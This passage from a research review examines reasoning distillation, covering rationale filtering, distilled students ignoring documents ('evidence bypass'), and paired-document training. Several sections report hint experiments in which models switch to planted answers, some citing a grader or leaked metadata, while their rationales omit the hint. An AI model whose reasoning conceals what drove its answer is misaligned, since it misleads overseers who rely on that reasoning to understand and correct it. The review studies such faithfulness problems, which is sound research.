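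The test also checks only the final answer. A student could ignore the prefix it was shown and solve the problem its own way, or finish with false steps that happen to end in the right answer. Prefix recovery therefore adds information about the student, but like the filter it is meant to improve, it doesn't check whether the steps are true.

High recovery doesn't make a solution worth training on either, since a student learns little from text it could already have written. Li, Guo and colleagues compared ordinary training with reverse KL, one way of matching the teacher's full token probabilities. On one test, reverse KL beat ordinary training by 15.8 points for fragile solutions and by 8.8 for the others. This suggests that developers should try teaching fragile solutions differently before discarding them. But the study didn't compare students trained on high-recovery and low-recovery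 solutions from the same pool, a comparison needed to justify using recovery as a filter.

Other methods use different criteria to choose rationales for a given student. *LARK* (2026) notes that several rationales for one question can all be correct and still give the student very different training signals. Several of the methods it reviews favour text to which the student already assigns a high probability. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) does nearly the opposite, favouring correct rationales to which the student assigns a fairly low probability because these leave more to learn. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) combines the two ideas by favouring tokens that have a low probability but still rank high among the student's options. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) keeps a rationale only if the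 student reaches the right answer after reading it, and drops questions that the student always gets right. The last approach seems the most sensible, since it removes both text that the student can't use and text that it doesn't need.

### Copying length without judgement

Students can also copy the surface of good rationales without learning what made them good. DeepSeek-R1 tends to write longer rationales for problems that people find harder. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between the length of its rationales and the time people took on the same problems. For six students distilled from R1, the correlation was only 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation, so training on R1's rationales made them worse at matching effort to difficulty. Their average accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 90.0%.

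Hu and colleagues attribute this to students inflating their text by a constant factor of about 2.44 on every problem. Their evidence is a line fitted to six pairs of models, using each model's average number of tokens divided by its accuracy. This shows that distilled students are wordier overall, but not that they lengthen their text equally on every problem. A constant factor also couldn't have lowered the correlation, because Hu and colleagues used the logarithm of length. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same amount to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The students must have lengthened their text by different factors on different problems.

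### What a step-level filter would have to show

One remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) removes rationales with wrong answers, then uses a language model to remove those with hallucinated or spurious steps. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) warns that such judges are expensive and noisy, and instead trains a model to write each claim in a fixed place and format so that a program can find and check it. This suits subjects like chess, where a program can work out whether a claim about the board is true, but few medical claims are so easy to check.

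To be worth using, a filter of this kind would first have to agree with experts about individual steps. Small disagreements matter because a rationale has many steps. DeepSeek-V3.2's medical rationales contained about 5.4 judged steps each. If errors were spread at random, the share of rationales without any would be

$$0.827^{5.4} \approx 0.36 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.976^{5.4} \approx 0.88$$

using the judge's error rate of 17.3% or the expert's rate of 2.4%. In practice errors probably cluster, so more rationales would pass in both cases. But a developer who trusted Kimi-K2.6 might throw away most of the teacher's text, when an expert would have kept nearly all of it.

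The filter would also have to improve what the student writes. The audit gives some reason to doubt that it would, since a teacher with mostly true steps still produced a student with many false ones. To test this, researchers should compare students trained on step-checked rationales with students trained on the same number of answer-filtered rationales for equally hard questions. Without matching number and difficulty, a filter could look harmful because it left less text, or helpful because it left easier questions. A student can learn to write text that one particular judge approves of, so researchers should score both students' steps with a different judge from the one used for filtering, and have clinicians check a sample larger than 150. They should also repeat the comparison with students of several sizes. If the false steps come mainly from gaps in the student's knowledge, even a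 perfect filter on the teacher's text will do little for small models, which need it most.

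## Does the student's answer depend on its rationale and evidence?

A student that answers questions about a document can use the document without using the rationale it writes, or use the rationale without the document. Suppose a paper reports that removing one component of a system lowers its F1, an accuracy score, by 0.4 points, and the question is how large the drop was. One student writes "The drop was 4.2 points", a memorized or merely plausible figure, and answers 4.2. Its answer may depend completely on its rationale, but it ignored the document. Another student ignores its rationale and takes 0.4 straight from the document, so it would still answer 0.4 if someone changed the rationale to say 4.2.

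Recent evidence on rationales is mostly indirect, because researchers have cut students' rationales short or planted hints in the question but have rarely given a current student a different rationale. The evidence on documents is more direct, because one study changed the documents' contents.

### Asking for the answer before the rationale

Jiang and colleagues tested whether their medical student model had started to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards, which might explain why its steps got worse while its accuracy rose. They had Qwen3-8B write a full rationale for each exam question, before and after distillation. They then cut each rationale off after zero to ten steps, added the words "The answer is (", and measured the probabilities of A, B, C and D. They tracked the probability of the option the model had chosen at the end of its full rationale, whether or not it was correct.

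They also recorded when the student committed to its answer, defined as the first cut at which its final choice leads the runner-up by at least 0.5 and keeps that lead at every later cut. Suppose the student ends up choosing C, and C has a probability of 0.60 with no rationale, 0.45 after one step, and at least 0.85 from the second step on. The student commits at step 2, and C's lowest probability is 0.45.

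| Average over the questions | Before distillation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer with no rationale | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Step at which the student commits | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Lowest probability during the rationale | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Steps that correct or backtrack | 6.8% | 8.2% |

A student that had learned to justify answers after the fact should have moved the other way on the first three measures. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the trained student doesn't just write its rationale to fit an answer it has already picked. The result is good evidence that distillation didn't make after-the-fact justification more common, but weaker evidence that the student uses most of what it writes. A probability of 0.64 is far above the 0.25 of a blind guess, and the average student commits to an answer before the end of its second step, although its rationales have about seven.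 Most of the text therefore comes after the answer is settled, so some of the false steps in the audit may not have affected the answer.

The lower starting probability could also have a simpler cause. Distillation trained the student to answer after a rationale, so the unfamiliar demand for an immediate answer may itself lower the probability. This explains the dip less well. The lowest probability was 0.06 below the starting value before distillation and 0.15 below it afterwards, even though the trained student writes fewer steps, which leaves fewer points where the probability could fall. The text does seem to affect the student more than it did before distillation. But nobody changed the text to test this, and Jiang and colleagues accept that their audit doesn't measure whether a rationale caused its answer.

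*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect in students distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It tested three of these students, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, alongside three ordinary instruction-tuned models and two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The questions were multiple choice, mostly of kinds where written reasoning had helped little in earlier work, such as common sense. The distilled students gave a different answer after the rationale than before it in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models.

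The 65% is close to what guessing would produce. A random first answer would differ from the final one 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, 75% with four options and 80% with five, and the question sets include all three. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that the distilled students started with their probability spread much more evenly over the options. These students often had no real answer before they wrote, so they can't have been justifying one. This is strong evidence, at least on these questions, against the idea that they answer first and explain later.

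These findings don't show that distillation always makes students rely on their rationales. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared different models, not the same model before and after distillation, and they note that the R1 students also lacked the training on human preferences that the others received. The medical student was already capable before Jiang and colleagues trained it further on short rationales, which is probably why it could still guess its eventual answer so well. How much a student needs its rationale seems to depend on how well it could answer without one.

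Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of the rationale. It usually stayed flat in the instruction-tuned models but rose in the distilled students, often sharply and often at the last step. They read this rise as a sign that the student needed the whole rationale. But the last step usually states the conclusion, so the jump may show only that the student copies its answer from there.

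### Influences that the rationale leaves out

In a second experiment, Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue pointing to a randomly chosen option. The cue was either a sentence saying a Stanford professor favoured that option or a tag that looked like leaked metadata. They kept the cases where the model switched to the cued option, then had GPT-4.1 judge whether the rationale gave the cue as a reason.

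If the cue alone had decided the answer, the cued option should have been very probable before the first step of the rationale. This was true of the reasoning models, even when the rationale openly mentioned the cue. In the two smaller distilled students, however, the cued option often became more probable during a rationale that never mentioned the cue. The cue, a professor's opinion, apparently affected what these students wrote, which in turn affected their answers.

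Such a rationale can be faithful in the sense that the answer depends on it, since a different rationale might well have led to a different answer. It would still mislead a reader about why the student chose that option. People can steer a student by editing its rationale only if the answer depends on that text, but this dependence isn't enough to show them what influenced the student.

Young ran a much larger test of this kind, though it covers teachers better than students. He gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. According to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the rationale acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

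Young's list of training methods doesn't describe any of the 12 models as distilled, but two of them have served as teachers in other studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases and QwQ-32B in 56.3%. Their students may therefore be learning from text that sometimes omits what led to the answer. Ordinary training questions contain no planted hints, though, so these rates don't measure how often such omissions occur in training text.

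The type of hint made a large difference:

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Rationale acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

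Young suggests that acknowledging social pressure is harder for models than discussing rule-breaking. Chance probably explains some of the difference in acknowledgment rates. He ran each question only once without a hint, and a model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, which leaves its rationale with no influence to acknowledge. Merely reordering the options to put the target first produced 186 switches. If 186 switches under each of the other hints were also accidental, they would make up 29% of the cases in the first row but 6% of those in the last. Removing them would raise the acknowledgment rate to about 50% in the first row and about 84% in the last, so a real difference would probably remain.

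The ranking of models is also less stable across Young's two main grading methods than he claims. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 does the grading and first under the other method, which searches for key phrases and then uses a panel of models to grade the unclear cases.

Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final responses. He takes this to mean that models suppress what they know about the hint. However, final responses are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so they would leave out a lot anyway. The gap still matters to anyone who sees only the final response, including a developer who trains a student on it.

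A hint test can show that a rationale omits a cause of the answer, but it can't show whether the answer depends on the rationale. A model that gives the hinted answer would pass the test if its rationale mentioned the hint, even if the answer was fixed before the rationale was written. It would fail if its rationale left out the hint, even if it reached the answer through the steps in that rationale.

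### Early answers, judges' ratings and attention

Other studies have looked for signs of dependence without changing anything the student reads or writes. Lee and colleagues found that a student became much worse at competition maths when it was trained on rationales from a teacher that had seen the answer. That student also tended to state its answer earlier in its own rationales. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the rationale on 48.7% of problems, compared with 36.5% for a student whose teacher hadn't seen the answer and 38.7% for the model before training. The gap remained on the 387 problems that all three solved, at 45.2% against 35.8%.

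So the student learned from the teacher to state the answer early, even though it didn't have the answers to the test problems. But a student may state a guess early and then check it properly, or settle on an answer long before stating it. The position of the answer therefore can't establish what the student used to reach it. The comparison also slightly overstates the effect, because the first student's rationales were about 29% longer, and a fifth of a longer text has more room for the answer to appear.

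Some papers report a "faithfulness" score that doesn't measure whether the student's answer depends on its rationale. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, a language model gives each student rationale a 1 if it supports the student's answer and a 0 if it doesn't, which measures only whether the two are consistent.

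Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, examined the models' internals instead. They wanted to prevent others from distilling a model without permission, so they looked for the sentences in a rationale that matter most to a student. They used attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it processes later text. Some attention heads, the units that do this weighing, repeatedly give weight to a few earlier sentences. The researchers found these heads in each model and scored every sentence by how much attention it received through them. The top sentences were often plans or expressions of doubt, such as a remark that the last step was a mistake.

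The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was itself distilled from R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both read the same 128 teacher rationales from each of two question sets. On maths problems, the correlation between the two models' rankings of the sentences rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it (1 would mean identical rankings). On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The overlap between the models' top five sentences also grew by roughly half a sentence.

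Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences. But the change is small, and the two models mostly agreed before distillation. A sentence that receives a lot of attention doesn't necessarily affect the answer, and they measured the student's attention on its teacher's text, not its own. They also had no comparison student trained on other maths text, which might have shifted its attention just as much. Students learned less when they deleted key sentences from the training rationales, but this shows that those sentences are useful for training, not that the student relies on them when it answers.

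### When the document changes

Xu and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the document by changing it. Their questions about scientific papers came from two datasets, QASPER (5,049 questions about papers on language processing) and PeerQA (579 questions taken from peer reviews). For each suitable question, they made a second version of the paper, changing one fact so that the correct answer also changed.

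One example is the sentence "Ablation reduces F1 by 4.2 points", where an ablation means removing part of a system to see what it contributes. In the altered paper, the drop is 0.4 points. The editing procedure also changes anything that depends on the figure, such as a table entry or a later mention of the result, because a leftover 4.2 would still support the old answer. The question, headings and rest of the paper stay the same. Automatic checks and then human reviewers rejected altered papers that didn't clearly support a single new answer.

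The student reads each version separately and answers afresh. If it answers 4.2 to the original and 0.4 to the altered version, it has followed the document. If it answers 4.2 both times, Xu and colleagues call this evidence bypass. They calculate the bypass rate only over questions that the student got right on the original:

$$\text{bypass} = P(\text{original answer on the altered document} \mid \text{correct on the original})$$

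Their main student was the base version of Qwen3-4B, and the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows the results on QASPER, in percent, for the untrained student and three kinds of training. For the fourth column, the researchers deleted the evidence, so the student should have said the document was insufficient. The last column shows the share of statements in the student's response that the document supports.

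| Training | Correct, original document | Correct, altered document | Bypass | Declines when evidence is missing | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Answer-filtered rationales | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |

Each kind of training that raised accuracy on the original documents also made the student worse on every other measure. On-policy distillation gained 3.4 points on the originals but lost 5.3 on the altered versions, a loss that testing only on the originals would have missed. The 8.7-point difference between the two changes has a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 12.4, so it is very unlikely to be noise.

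Because the trained students got more originals right, their bypass rates cover slightly different sets of questions. Multiplying each rate by accuracy on the originals makes them comparable. The untrained student gave the old answer to both versions on about 10 of every 100 questions, the student trained on filtered rationales on about 15, and the on-policy student on about 19, so the increase remains after this adjustment. But even the on-policy student answered 39.2% of the altered questions correctly, which it could hardly have done from memory, so it was still using the documents, though less than before.

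Other edits help rule out the possibility that distillation just made the student fragile. When Xu and colleagues reworded the decisive passage without changing its meaning, the on-policy student kept nearly all of its gain, with 51.9% correct against 48.7% before training. Adding irrelevant paragraphs also did little harm, and the student got worse only when the edits changed or removed the evidence.

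The students' written reasons also got worse. The prompt told them to use only the document, to list their claims one at a time with the paragraphs that supported them, and then to answer. After on-policy distillation, the share of supported claims fell by nearly 13 points. Experts who didn't know which model had written each claim also found more errors, 38.3% against 28.5%. These results fit both the first student in the F1 example, which writes a remembered figure into its rationale and then answers from it, and a student that picks its answer from memory and fills in the claims afterwards. Xu and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish the two because they didn't change the claims to see whether the answer changed.

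### What the student already believed

To see where the old answers came from, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the untrained student favoured the original answer without a document. They split the questions into four equal groups by how strong this preference was. The table gives the bypass rate in each group.

| Student | Weakest preference | Second | Third | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
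| Untrained | 12% | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| On-policy distillation | 17% | 24% | 34% | 49% |

Distillation increased bypass by 5 points on questions where the student had little preference and by 20 points where its preference was strongest. Where the student already preferred the original answer, it kept that answer almost half the time after the document changed. This is a correlation, and questions with strong preferences may differ in other ways, such as having more conventional answers. But both rows contain the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain why the gap between the rows widens as the preference gets stronger.

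Part of the explanation is that ordinary training doesn't penalize a student for relying on its preference. At each token, the loss in on-policy distillation compares the student's probabilities $p$ with the teacher's probabilities $r$:

$$\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{r(v)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. Suppose the only candidates are "4.2" and "0.4". The student assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 from memory, and the teacher, given the original paper, assigns 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is about 0.04, so training changes the student very little. If the training set had contained the altered paper, the teacher might have assigned 0.1 and 0.9, and the same student would have had a loss of about 1.36. Ordinary training pairs each question with only one document, so it never includes that second case.

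Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any student that reads the documents and does well in training, there is another that uses only the questions and does exactly as well in training, because each question always appears with the same document. The proof doesn't explain why training would favor the second kind of student. The test papers weren't in the training set, so the student can't have memorized their answers during distillation and must have relied more on what it already knew. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger reasoning gave models better access to their existing knowledge, and something similar may have happened here.

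### Showing the teacher the decisive passage

Xu and colleagues also varied the training, and giving the teacher more information while it scored the student's text had the largest effect. The student never received this information in training or in the test.

| What the teacher sees | Correct, original document | Correct, altered document | Bypass | Supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and document | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
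| Also which paragraphs hold the evidence | 57.3 | 47.8 | 22.8 | 68.2 |
| Also the exact decisive passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 | 76.0 |

After distillation with the exact passage, the student was more accurate on both versions of the papers than before training, and its bypass rate was lower than the untrained student's 20.1%, even though it still saw only one document per question. Single-document training can therefore lead to bypass but doesn't always, and much of the problem seems to lie in what the teacher rewards. A teacher that has to find one sentence in a long paper may sometimes miss it and reward whatever answer is plausible. Xu and colleagues give no bypass rate for the teacher, so it isn't clear how much of the student's bypass came from the teacher.

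The other changes helped less or lowered accuracy on the original documents. One weighted the comparison by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, which penalizes the student more for leaving out what the teacher would have written. In its most effective setting, this cut bypass to 24.5% and raised accuracy on altered documents to 45.7%, but accuracy on the originals fell to 48.9%, which eliminated the benefit of distillation. Training only on the quarter of tokens where the student was least certain gave worse results, with 43.8% accuracy on the originals and 38.2% bypass.

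### Training on paired documents

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is to put both versions of each paper into the training set. The student writes a response to each, and the teacher scores both. They add a second loss that compares the two candidate answers directly. Let $D^0$ be the original document and $a^0$ its answer, and let $D^1$ and $a^1$ be the altered ones. The score $s(a \mid D)$ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to answer $a$ after reading the question and document $D$. The loss is

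$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \left[m - s(a^0 \mid D^0) + s(a^1 \mid D^0)\right]_+ + \left[m - s(a^1 \mid D^1) + s(a^0 \mid D^1)\right]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is a margin, set to 0.2. The loss is zero only if, under each document, the answer that document supports beats the other by at least the margin.

A student that ignores the document can't achieve this. Its scores are the same whichever version it reads, so its preference for the original answer is a single number, $d = s(a^0) - s(a^1)$, and its loss is

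$$[m - d]_+ + [m + d]_+ \geq 2m = 0.4$$

If the student prefers 4.2 by $d = 1$, the first term is zero but the second is 1.2. If it has no preference, each term is 0.2. No value of $d$ brings the total below 0.4. Accuracy is limited in the same way, because a student that always gives one answer can be right about only one of the two documents. SCOTT's counterfactual loss is similar, but it changes the rationale and keeps the question fixed.

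For a fair comparison, Xu and colleagues gave standard distillation the same number of documents and the same amount of teacher scoring. On QASPER, the student trained on pairs got 51.9% of the originals right, half a point less than with standard distillation, and 42.7% of the altered versions, 3.5 points more. Its bypass rate was 25.9%, down from 35.8%. Bypass fell most, from 49% to 35%, where the student's earlier preference was strongest.

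They repeated the experiment on PeerQA and with a smaller student. Accuracy fell on altered documents, and the last column below shows how much of that drop the pairs reversed.

| Dataset, student | Standard distillation, original documents | Standard distillation, altered documents | Loss recovered by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER, 1.7 billion parameters | +2.6 points | −3.4 points | 59% |
| QASPER, 4 billion | +3.4 | −5.3 | 66% |
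| PeerQA, 1.7 billion | +2.9 | −4.5 | 62% |
| PeerQA, 4 billion | +2.1 | −2.6 | 54% |

In all four cases, the student kept 80% to 85% of the gain on the original documents. The remedy is only partial, however, because the main student was still less accurate on altered documents than before any training, and it still bypassed the evidence more often.

Comparisons between versions of the method suggest that the paired answers accounted for most of its gains. When Xu and colleagues used both documents but left out the second loss, bypass fell to 27.2%, but accuracy on altered documents was only 38.5%, slightly lower than with standard distillation. The student repeated the old answer less often but was no better at finding the new one. When they dropped the teacher and trained only on the paired answers, bypass was 25.3% and accuracy on altered documents was 42.0%. The full method beat this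 version by 1.4 points in accuracy on the originals, 0.7 in accuracy on altered documents and 1.6 in the share of supported statements.

It is also unclear why a developer would use pairs instead of showing the teacher the decisive passage. Xu and colleagues treat that passage as information a developer wouldn't normally have. But to make pairs, they start from the same annotated passages, then edit and check a second copy of every paper. Showing the teacher the passage takes less work and gave far better results on every measure. They didn't test the two methods together.

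Another limitation of the paired loss is that it scores each answer directly after the question and document, with no rationale in between. It therefore trains the student to get from the document to the answer without using its rationale. A student trained this way might follow the document more closely but depend less on the rationale it writes. Nobody has tested this.

### A test of whether current students ignore their rationales

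*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which concerns examples placed in a model's prompt, describes a faithful rationale as one through which the input influences the answer. To tell such a rationale from a shortcut, researchers need to change the rationale and the input separately, holding the other fixed each time.

Paired documents make this easy to do with natural text. Suppose a paper says that a system scores 80.0 in full and 75.8 without one component, and the question asks for the drop. The altered version says 79.6 in place of 75.8, so the drop is 0.4 instead of 4.2. The student first writes a rationale for each version. The researchers cut both rationales off before the subtraction, so that the student can't simply copy the answer, and then give it every combination of document and rationale. Three kinds of student would give different answers:

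| Document supports | Rationale leads to | Student that follows its rationale | Student that reads only the document | Student that answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

The effect of the rationale is how much more often the student answers 0.4 in the second row than in the first. If it does so on 70 of 100 questions in the second row and 5 in the first, the effect is 65 percentage points. The effect of the document is the same difference between the third row and the first. The student generates both rationales, so the test avoids the strange text that made SCOTT's scrambled-token results hard to interpret.

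The student may correct a rationale that contradicts the document, so the researchers should let it continue writing before it answers and count the cases with a written correction separately. If it writes "the paper actually says 75.8" and then answers 4.2, its answer still depends on its text, whereas if it answers 4.2 without a correction, it has bypassed that text. Two controls would also help. One is a reworded rationale with the same content, which shouldn't change the answer. The other is a second rationale that the student wrote for the same document, which shows how much its answers vary anyway.

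Researchers should run the test on the same base model before training and after each kind of training: answers only, filtered rationales, on-policy distillation and paired documents. They should include students of several sizes, because earlier work found signs that more capable models depend less on their rationales. They should also include both one-step and multi-step questions, and record whether the student can answer each one without a rationale.

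If the rationale has almost no effect on the answer even on long problems, and the students write no corrections, they ignore their rationales. If the effect is large on long problems and small on easy ones, they ignore the rationale only when they don't need it. A small effect is due to distillation only if it is smaller after training than before on the same questions.
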